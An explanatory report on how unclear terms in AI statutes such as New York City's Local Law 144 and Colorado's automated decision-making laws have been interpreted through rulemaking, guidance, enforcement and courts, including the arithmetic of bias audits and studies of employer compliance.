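# Ambiguous wording in enacted AI laws and how it has been resolved

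## What makes a statute unclear, and who settles its meaning?

AI laws put duties on organizations that build or use automated systems. For instance, an employer may have to audit its hiring software for bias, or a political campaign may have to label a synthetic video. New York City, Colorado, California, the European Union and many other jurisdictions have enacted such laws. A good number of these laws depend on a phrase that had no settled meaning when enacted, such as "substantially assist", "materially deceptive" or "high-level summary". People may have to comply before lawyers finish arguing about what these phrases mean, which can take years.

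The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the state's new law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers only technology used to "materially influence" a decision about a job, a school place or something similarly important. It is unclear whether this includes software that ranks job applicants if a recruiter glances at the ranking, reads the top twenty applications and mostly agrees with it. When the state's Attorney General published draft rules on 11 August 2026, regulators had not decided, and they asked the public to help them choose between two tests. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. Meanwhile, employers using such software have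 to sign vendor contracts, write notices and train reviewers without knowing whether the law requires it.

### Four kinds of unclear wording

People tend to call all of this ambiguity. Strictly, the word fits one problem out of four:

- Two distinct readings (ambiguity in the strict sense). A law on "hiring and promotion software" could cover software that does either job, or only software that does both.
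- A word of degree (vagueness). A law covers software that plays a "substantial" part in a decision, and nobody knows whether a score that counts for a tenth of the total qualifies.
- Silence. A law orders "the company" to notify applicants, with nothing on which company that is when an employer rents its tool from a vendor.
- A question left to an agency on purpose. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires operators to report further safety metrics each year "as determined by the attorney general".

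A legislature can fix an ambiguous phrase like "hiring and promotion" by changing a word. A vague term like "substantial" is harder to fix because someone has to pick a threshold, and any threshold will look arbitrary to those who fall just on the wrong side of it. Silence often hides a policy dispute that the drafters missed or avoided. Legislatures delegate to agencies on purpose, but this can leave companies just as stuck until the agency acts. The Colorado Attorney General notes in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* that the chatbot law gives no further detail on the yearly reports. The office chose to write rules for them even though the law did not require any.

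Researchers can also measure ambiguity by how much readers disagree, without identifying its cause. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) ask a panel of raters whether a rule permits each of a set of concrete cases and, separately, whether it prohibits each one. If x is the average share of the panel's verdicts on a case that are "permitted", the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x). This is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 when the panel splits nine to one, and 1 when it splits evenly. The rule's score is the average over all the cases. Part of the score comes from raters who are themselves undecided, and the rest from raters who disagree with one another.

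The evidence for the measure is preliminary, because simulated raters' scores were shown to correlate with human raters' scores in only the one domain tested. But the definition is useful even without the scores, because it defines unclarity relative to particular cases and readers. Colorado's phrase, for example, leaves little doubt when applied to software that rejects applicants with no human involved.

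### No vehicles in the park

The Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a similar point in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes are harder cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) sums up Hart's argument as the claim that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones.

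Better drafting changes which cases are unclear but doesn't eliminate them. Narrowing a ban on "vehicles" to "motor vehicles" would clearly exclude bicycles, but someone would still have to decide whether it covers electric bikes and mobility scooters. A list of banned machines would be clearer still, until someone invents a machine that is not on it. Justice Thurgood Marshall acknowledged this limit in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972): "Condemned to the use of words, we can never expect mathematical certainty".

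Fuller (1958), replying to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that the words of a rule can never decide a case by themselves, even when the case falls within their core meaning. Suppose local patriots want to set a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, yet it is hard to believe that whoever wrote the rule against vehicles wanted to keep it out.

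A statute can be unclear when its wording covers something the legislature may not have meant to regulate. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked Colorado to confirm that the Act does not cover simple "if-then" cutoff rules, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion of their own. A spreadsheet that drops every applicant without a driving licence is automated and does decide something, but it is unclear whether the legislature was concerned with such tools.

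### Why AI laws are prone to it

Legislators who write about AI have to define something that keeps changing. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that "AI model" and "AI system" still lack clear, consistent definitions. Most official definitions descend from work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the team says the OECD's later revisions made the confusion worse. The team found 83 definitions of systems and related terms, compared with 43 of models, although the EU AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties.

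The law is even less clear on newer technology such as agentic AI (software that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision). *Mind The Gap* (2026) reports that agentic AI has no binding legal definition, only non-binding ones that conflict. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition requires several agents, while New Zealand's requires one.

Drafters must also decide how much a tool's output has to count in a decision before the law applies. Software that scores applicants or tenants usually advises a person, who may follow the score, overrule it or barely read it. If a law covers only fully automated decisions, a company can avoid it by having a clerk approve each result. If it covers every decision that involves software, it applies even when the software is a calendar or spell-checker. Drafters therefore write a reliance test, the part of the statute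 that sets a threshold between these extremes, usually with a word of degree.

AI products also pass through several hands. One company trains a model, another builds an app on it, and a third uses the app to screen tenants, so the law has to assign the duty to someone. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat case in China, where a court convicted the developers of a chat app of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app rather than the underlying model because parts of the app had drawn out the behaviour. Colorado faces a civil version of the problem. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) lists among the state's open questions how to divide responsibility when a company relies on a vendor's tool.

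Some of the openness is deliberate. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard argument for it: open language lets a law adapt to unforeseen circumstances, but makes it harder to interpret and enforce. Another argument is political: loose wording lets people who agree on a goal postpone arguing about the details. Dong and colleagues tested a version of this argument on two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents. Legislators who trade votes on a bill may behave differently.

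### Five ways to settle a meaning

Once a law is in force, or about to be, five things can settle what it means.

| Route | Who acts | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rule | An agency that has power from the statute, after public notice and comment | Yes, unless a court finds that the rule goes beyond the statute |
| Guidance | An agency, through an FAQ or similar document | Not on courts, and the agency can rewrite it |
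| Enforcement discretion or delay | The official who enforces the law | No; the official or a successor can change course |
| Court judgment | A judge, once someone brings a case | Yes on the parties, and on lower courts if a higher court rules |
| Amendment or repeal | The legislature | Yes, on everyone |

Rules give the fullest answer, but they are slow. Colorado's ADMT law ordered the Attorney General to adopt rules before 1 January 2027. The office took informal comments until 13 July 2026, filed a draft in August, issued a revised draft on 6 October and set a hearing for 26 October. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law quoted the statute's definition of "materially influence" and asked for public input on it. This schedule left companies about two months between the hearing and the start date. Rules can also be challenged. Crenshaw argues that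 several provisions of the Colorado draft go further than the statute allows, and a company could later make the same argument in court. Once finished, though, rules can supply detail that a statute lacks. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes that California's new ADMT rules give substance to what was "essentially a placeholder" in the state's privacy statute.

Guidance is faster because the agency can skip most of that procedure. For example, the European Commission published guidelines in 2025 on what counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act. A company that follows guidance has a decent argument that it acted in good faith, but a judge may still read the statute differently.

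Enforcement discretion is the quickest way to resolve unclear wording, but the least reliable. In a cover letter to the October draft, the Colorado Attorney General's office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that the promise does not bind later decisions and that nobody has defined the violations it refers to. The Chamber has an interest in delay, but the complaint is correct on these points. Where a statute also lets private people sue, an official's restraint does not prevent those suits.

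Courts must wait for a dispute before they can interpret a statute. Federal courts also have no power to narrow a state law by interpretation, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Grayned*. They must work out how the state's own courts would interpret the law, sometimes before any of those courts has ruled. They may still issue a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement while the lawsuit runs.

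In principle, amending a statute is the cleanest way to settle its meaning. Colorado's legislature repealed and replaced the state's 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before the act had taken effect. But a new law can introduce new uncertainty, as Colorado's replacement did with the phrase "materially influence".

### What an agency's reading is worth in court

The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that for forty years federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous federal statute, under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to use independent judgment. *A Year After Loper Bright* (2025), by the law firm K&L Gates, points out that the decision rests on the Administrative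 Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, so state courts remain free to apply their own rules to state and city agencies.

The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) sorts the states by how their courts treat an agency's reading of a statute. As of September 2025, courts in 22 states tend to defer to agencies, courts in 7 may defer, courts in 6 may give the agency's view some weight, and courts in 15 do neither. Some state courts distinguish deference, which obliges the judge to follow the agency, from weight, which only allows the agency's view to persuade. The trend is away from deference. *With Chevron gone, states must finish the job on judicial deference* (Cavanaugh, 2026), written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against deference, counts nineteen states that had ended it by February 2026. In those states, a company that relies on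 an agency's view of an AI law has to consider whether a judge would reach the same view independently.

### When the wording is too unclear to enforce

Sometimes a court strikes down unclear wording instead of interpreting it. Under the US constitutional doctrine called void for vagueness, a law fails if it does not give people of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids, or if it has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. The usual source for this test is *Grayned*. Richard Grayned had joined about 200 people in a demonstration outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois. He was convicted under, among other things, a city ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Supreme Court called the question close but upheld the ordinance, because it applied only next to a school, during school hours, to people who acted willfully,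 and because the Court read it to require actual or imminent disruption of normal school activity. The Court contrasted it with an ordinance it had struck down a year earlier, which punished groups on the sidewalk for "annoying" passers-by.

*Grayned* also explains that speech gets special treatment because people who are unsure what the law forbids will avoid saying things they have a right to say. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) requires "rigorous adherence" to fair notice and clear standards when speech is at stake. Under the Commission's 2001 guidance on indecent broadcasts, the fact that swearing or nudity was brief and isolated counted in the broadcaster's favour. In 2004 the Commission announced that a single expletive could break the law, then applied this view to shows that had already aired. It fined 45 ABC stations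 $27,500 each over about seven seconds of nudity. The Court set the orders aside for lack of fair notice, without deciding whether the policy itself was constitutional.

Under the same opinion, a law is vague only if it is unclear which fact someone must prove, not because that fact is hard to prove. For a reliance test, the difficulty of finding out whether a recruiter really looked at a score is therefore a problem of proof, while uncertainty about whether looking is enough to count as reliance is a vagueness problem.

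Few laws fail the vagueness test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), challengers face a high bar. Courts tolerate more imprecision in civil laws than in criminal ones, and they usually ask whether a law is vague on the facts of the case before them. For example, a court found a ban on drugs "substantially similar" to illegal ones too vague in a case where scientists disagreed about whether the substance at issue was similar. A civil law on hiring software therefore has a good chance of surviving a vagueness challenge even if a key term is imprecise. Deepfake laws are more vulnerable because they restrict speech and some carry criminal penalties.

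In *Fox*, the government also argued that the Commission had not fined Fox and had promised not to hold the broadcasts against the company later. The Court rejected this argument because the Commission still had the legal power to hold them against Fox. A state that defends an unclear AI law by promising to enforce it leniently should expect the same answer.

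## What did New York City's hiring-audit law leave open, and what followed?

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021), an employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT) to screen people unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

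The law defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation and "is used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Whether the law applies to a particular employer depends mostly on that phrase, and the council passed the law in November 2021 without defining "substantially assist".

### What the statute left open

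The statute left at least six matters unsettled:

- How much a score has to count before it "substantially" assists a recruiter.
- Which software the law covers. The definition includes anything derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, "data analytics" or artificial intelligence, and "data analytics" could describe almost any calculation.
- Where the law applies. It covers screening of "candidates for employment or employees for promotion within the city". Grammatically, "within the city" could describe the screening, the job or only the promotion. The duty to give notice uses a different phrase and protects a candidate who "resides in the city".
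- What happens with remote jobs, which have no obvious location.
- Who counts as an "independent auditor".
- How an auditor should measure bias. The council asked for a test of "disparate impact", which means that a tool favours one group over another, whatever the employer intended. It gave no formula.

The council included an exclusion to limit the law's scope, but it created another ambiguity. The law does not cover a tool that "does not automate, support, substantially assist or replace" decisions and has no material impact on people, such as a spam filter, a calculator or a spreadsheet. Software that merely supports a decision therefore fits neither the definition nor the exclusion. Spreadsheets are also listed as excluded, even though an employer can easily put a scoring formula into one.

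The law also requires employers to let candidates request "an alternative selection process or accommodation", but it does not specify whether the employer has to agree. The city's later rule resolved this in employers' favour, as nothing in it requires them to provide an alternative process.

### From the first draft to enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had to fill these gaps. The statute was due to take effect on 1 January 2023. The department published draft rules on 23 September 2022 and held a hearing on 4 November. It published a second draft on 23 December, held another hearing on 23 January 2023, and adopted the final rule in April. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) gives the rule's effective date as 5 July 2023.

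The law still took effect on time, on 1 January 2023, but enforcement began on 5 July, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). For those six months employers had a legal duty that the city had chosen not to enforce, and for about half of that time they had no final definition of the law's key phrase. The FAQ is dated 29 June 2023, six days before enforcement began.

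In its December draft, the department reworked the definition of an AEDT "to ensure greater focus", barred auditors who worked for or had a financial stake in the companies concerned, and replaced the formula for tools that score people. In April it widened the definition of covered software and let auditors leave very small groups out of the calculations. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, counted 46 public comments on the December draft and found that vendors generally asked for a narrower law and civil society groups for a broader one.

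Under the December draft's software definition, the law covered only techniques whose developers had refined the inputs and parameters through cross-validation or on separate training and testing data, which are standard ways to check a model on examples it has not seen. The law firm Proskauer pointed out that the department deleted this condition in April but kept its narrow reading of "substantially assist or replace". So more kinds of software could fall under the law, but only if employers relied on them heavily enough.

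### How much the score has to count

In the final rule, which accompanies the New York City Council's law in the city's published materials, to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" means any one of these:

1. to rely "solely on a simplified output" (a score, tag, classification, ranking and so on) "with no other factors considered";
2. to use a simplified output as one of a set of criteria, where it "is weighted more than any other criterion in the set";
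3. to let such an output "overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making".

The rule is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of the statute. Most people would probably agree that a score worth 45% of the total substantially assists a decision, but under the rule it doesn't if an interview is worth the other 55%. The test is whether the score has the largest weight, regardless of how large that weight is.

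| How the employer uses the score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| The score alone decides who gets an interview | Yes |
| The score counts for 45% and an interview for 55% | No |
| The score and an interview count for 50% each | No, because neither outweighs the other |
| The score counts for 11% and nine other criteria for just under 10% each | Yes |
| A recruiter rejects someone and the employer reverses the decision because of the score | Yes |
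| A recruiter reads the score and the CV together and forms an overall impression | Unclear |

Whether the law applies can also depend on how the employer counts its criteria. Suppose a score is worth 40%, and experience, references and an interview are worth 20% each. The score outweighs each of the others, so the law applies. If the employer merges the other three into a single "recruiter's assessment" worth 60%, the law no longer applies, even though every applicant's chances are the same.

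The last row of the table is probably the most common case, and the rule helps least there. The department replaced a vague word with a fairly precise comparison of weights. But a recruiter who forms one overall impression may never have given the score a weight, so even complete evidence might not settle the comparison.

The law is clearer about screening than many employers seem to have assumed. It covers screening at any stage, and the rule defines "screen" as deciding whether someone should advance. In the rule's example, an employer that uses a tool to screen CVs and schedule interviews needs an audit even though people make the final hiring decision. By the same logic, if a tool ranks 500 applicants and nobody opens the bottom 400 CVs, the tool's output was the only factor for those 400. Wright and colleagues found employers whose notices said they did not rely solely on such tools,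 but that statement is not enough to put them outside the law.

The test depends on how an employer uses the software, so two employers can use the same model and only one of them needs an audit. Wright and colleagues would prefer to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They accept that the present test gives employers a reason to rely less on the software. But an employer can also avoid the audit by describing its process differently, and outsiders have no way to check the description.

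### Which software, which jobs and which auditors

The final rule covers mathematical, computer-based techniques that generate a prediction or classification, if a computer "at least in part" identifies the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters to improve accuracy. A checklist is therefore outside the law if a manager chose its scoring, such as two points for a degree and one for a certificate. Groves and colleagues point out that this exempts a model with deliberately discriminatory weights if someone set them by hand. They also think the definition confines the law to deep learning, the large neural networks behind most recent AI. That reading seems too narrow, because a computer also works out how much each input matters in an ordinary statistical regression.

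The department's FAQ omits "at least in part" from its description of the same condition. A vendor whose staff chose the inputs and let the computer set only the weights could therefore argue that its product is exempt. The argument should fail because the rule is binding and the FAQ is not, but an employer who read only the FAQ might believe it.

The rule also excludes tools that only translate or transcribe text, such as software that turns a recorded interview into a transcript. It defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, which leaves out much of modern recruiting. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer can use software to scan a bank of CVs, contact promising people or invite applications without an audit or a notice. The law does not protect people the software passes over at that stage, and they probably never learn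 that an employer considered them.

The final rule does not define the law's geographic scope, so employers have to use the FAQ. It says the law applies if the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, if a fully remote job has a city office as "the location associated with it", or if an employment agency in the city uses the tool. Only city residents have a right to notice. A New Jersey resident who applies for a job in Manhattan therefore benefits from an audit but has no right to notice. A Brooklyn resident who applies directly to an employer for a job in Newark gets neither. The FAQ does not explain how to tell which office a remote job is associated with. Wright and colleagues take it to mean the office to which the job primarily reports. That reading is sensible, but a court could choose another.

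The rule requires auditors to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". It disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. There is no list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product if someone independent carries it out, but the employer remains responsible for making sure that an audit has been done.

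Auditors did not agree on what independence required. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, and heard that some employers had done early audits in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough. The final rule seems to forbid this, since an employee of the company has an employment relationship with it. The rule is less clear about whether an auditor can also sell advice to the client. Some interviewees saw no conflict, while others thought that an auditor should only assess, and avoided calling themselves auditors for that reason. Two pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on corporate accounting that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. New York's rule has no equivalent. Read literally, a "direct financial interest" might include the audit fee,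 but the department can hardly have meant that, since it would disqualify anyone who charges for the work.

### The arithmetic of a bias audit

The rule is most exact about the calculations. For a tool that selects people, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of the group that moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and the tool selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rate is 100/200, or 50%, for men and 60/150, or 40%, for women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, and the men's is 1 because they have the highest selection rate. Auditors have to repeat this for race and ethnicity, and again for combinations such as Black women or Asian men.

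Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from US federal anti-discrimination practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory and deserves a closer look. If the tool had chosen 59 women instead of 60, the ratio would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.787. Local Law 144 contains no such threshold. The FAQ confirms that the law does not require an employer to do anything in response to a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

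In one of the department's own examples, the results table for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" shows an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that posted that table would meet the audit requirements, and this law would not stop it from using the tool.

The combined categories can catch gaps that the simpler ones miss, but they often involve very few people. In the department's other example, a CV screener has ratios of at least 0.97 for sex and 0.84 for race, but the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is 0.789 because the tool selected 7 of 17. Selecting one more would have raised it to about 0.90. The final rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. Those 17 women are 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio, though the published summary would still have to give their number and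 selection rate and justify the omission. This exception is sound because ratios from tiny groups are mostly noise, but it also means that the smallest minorities get the least information from the law. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out 20% of the ratios in the published audits they analysed for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

#### Tools that produce scores

Many tools score every candidate without selecting anyone. The September 2022 draft compared groups' average scores, which was a poor measure partly because the ratio depends on the scale. Averages of 50 and 40 give a ratio of 0.8, but if the vendor adds 100 points to every score, the same gap gives 0.93.

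From December the department used a different method. The auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then calculates the share of each group that scored above it, which is the group's scoring rate under the rule. In the "culture fit" example, 54.3% of the 92 men and 44.7% of the 76 women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.447/0.543, or 0.82.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that the median method can also miss serious bias, because it tests only one cut-off. An employer with 1,000 applicants for ten jobs would select from well above the median. In one of their constructed examples, two groups have the same average and median score, 50, but one group's scores are bunched together and the other's are spread out. The median method gives a perfect ratio of 1 however different the spreads are. With standard deviations of 6 and 14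 points, one of the cases they plot, an employer that interviews only people who score above 60 would let through about 5% of the bunched group and 24% of the spread-out group, a ratio of 0.2. With a low cut-off, the spread-out group is disadvantaged instead.

Two proposed measures use every possible cut-off. One averages the impact ratio across all of them. The other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8, so a tool that is fair at the median but unfair at nearly every other cut-off would score low.

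They then tried the methods on data from a recruitment company, which had ten scoring models and about 77,000 candidates of known sex and ethnicity. The company passed anyone who scored at least 50 out of 100. Testing each model for sex and ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, at least one group's ratio fell below 0.8 under either the median method or the company's actual cut-off, but not both. In three of those four, the median method missed a gap that existed at the actual cut-off. For example, under one model, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off.

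The city's method agreed with the real cut-off in 16 of 20 comparisons, at a company whose cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the two methods should agree most. Employers with stricter cut-offs might see bigger differences, though one company's data isn't enough to tell how much bigger. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, a firm that has carried out audits under the law, so they had a commercial interest in the question, but anyone can check the arithmetic. They say that when an employer has a known cut-off, the best approach is to test the results at that cut-off. But the rule bases the choice of method on what the tool produces, so a tool that issues scores appears to get the median test even if the employer rejects everyone below 80.

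#### Which data to use

An exact formula is of limited use if the auditor can choose the data. The rule requires historical data from actual use of the tool, which several employers may pool. If there is too little to conduct a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data instead. The rule introduced this phrase, and the department has declined to define it. The FAQ lets the auditor decide whether there is enough historical data and sets no requirements for test data, to allow "flexibility and development of best practices".

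One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of a client's data that would give "stellar results". The department forbids guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees reported that it happened anyway, often from people's names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data requirements and data reliability among the law's problems. They work for Eticas.ai, which built software to automate these audits.

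### What employers did

To try to find out how many employers had complied, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

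Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The sample came mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs and provides little information about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers drew it from a list that also included employers from an earlier pilot search for audits. If anything, this would raise the count, so the true share of New York employers with a published audit was probably lower than 5%. Groves and colleagues found 19 audits in a less systematic search, five of them from vendors that the law does not regulate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body where Groves worked, put the total at around 20 employers citywide.

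Wright and colleagues argue that the numbers are not enough to conclude that nearly everyone was breaking the law. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether the law required any. They give seven explanations for a missing document, which have very different legal consequences.

| Why a job seeker finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
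|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
| It uses a tool and has decided that the law does not apply | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
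| It sends its notices by post or email | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

The third row matters most because of the reliance test. Employers decide for themselves whether a score outweighs their other criteria, and they do not have to publish or explain the decision. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish a company that studied the rule and concluded it was exempt from one that ignored the law.

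Some evidence suggests that many employers decided they were exempt. Consumer Reports, the magazine and consumer group, emailed the employers in the study to ask whether the students had missed anything, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Another employer in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an AEDT. These replies can't be generalized to the whole city, because only 26 employers answered and those who thought they had a good excuse may have been more likely to reply.

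The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed said much the same. Several complained that the law's scope was too open to interpretation, and one said clients often asked first whether an audit was a good use of resources. The researchers conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. This conclusion fits the other evidence, but most of the interviewees sell audits and would gain from a wider law, and some of the researchers had filed comments on the draft rules.

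#### The audits that employers published

The published audits were very favourable. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios from 13 distinct reports, and only nine were below 0.8. Nearly all the tools may have been fair, but auditors in the interviews said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the students began their search. The researchers say this pattern is what one would expect if employers had hidden bad results, but that it does not prove they did.

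Employers have an incentive to withhold an unfavorable audit. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to any rejected applicant who wants to sue, and to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination. Withholding the audit risks a city fine of up to $1,500 a day, and Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. That figure is uncertain because the statute does not specify whether violations accumulate by tool, by applicant or by job posting. A federal lawsuit could cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client not to publish.

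Employers who wanted to comply had trouble too, because the law puts the duty on them, but vendors usually hold the data and the law doesn't require them to share it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles, and others said non-disclosure agreements kept them from the data they needed.

### Complaints, enforcement and the state's audit

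The city mostly relies on complaints to enforce the law, but the people who could complain usually know little. In its FAQ, the department asks complainants for the tool's name and type and an explanation of the suspected violation, and gives "AEDT used without notice" as an example. An applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know which tool the employer used, or even that it used one. Even a proper notice only has to disclose that the employer uses an AEDT and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. When Wright and colleagues published their study in June 2024, they knew of no complaint to the department in the law's first year.

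In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized, among other things, the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

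The second criticism is not surprising given the Cornell students' experience. An employer's website shows whether an audit has been posted, but not whether the employer needed one. To find that out, an inspector would have to ask how recruiters use the score and what else they consider, then decide whether to believe the answer. Better handling of complaints would not remove this difficulty, which comes from the reliance test.

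The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which told employers to prepare for stronger and more structured enforcement. DLA Piper gave similar advice. Both firms sell advice to employers, so they have some reason to stress the risk. In August 2026, a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, still cited the December audit in describing "significant enforcement gaps".

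New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees, but it does not address the disputed wording. Employers still decide for themselves whether a score outweighs everything else they consider.

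## Why did Colorado's 2024 AI Act never take effect?

In May 2024 Colorado enacted the first broad US state law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) aimed to stop these systems from discriminating against people who apply for jobs, loans, homes and similar things. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators delayed it to 30 June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before anyone had to obey it. Companies had complained from the beginning that its requirements were vague. Their complaint was valid, but disagreement about how much the act should cover probably did more to stop it.

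### What the act required

The act put most of its duties on the developers (makers) and deployers (users) of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning any system that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. It required both to use "reasonable care" to protect Colorado residents from algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to give deployers documents about a system's training data, limits and testing. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and tell people before using a system to help make a consequential decision about them. They also had to explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal.

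Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from some of these requirements if they met further conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Only the state's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, could enforce the act. Each violation carried a $20,000 penalty, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, filed to block the act.

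### Four disputed terms

The act defined a "consequential decision" as one with "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident could get education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. Rejecting a job applicant clearly counted. But the act did not define "employment opportunity", so it was unclear whether the term covered software that chooses who sees a job advertisement or who gets the better shifts. It also set no threshold for "material". Software that adds $3 a month to a tenant's rent affects the cost of housing, but a court might not call the effect significant.

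The act tested reliance on AI with the term "substantial factor", which it defined in two parts. Under the first, a factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, assisted in making the decision, and was "capable of altering the outcome". Under the second, the term "includes any use" of an AI system to generate a prediction, recommendation or other content about someone "that is used as a basis" for the decision.

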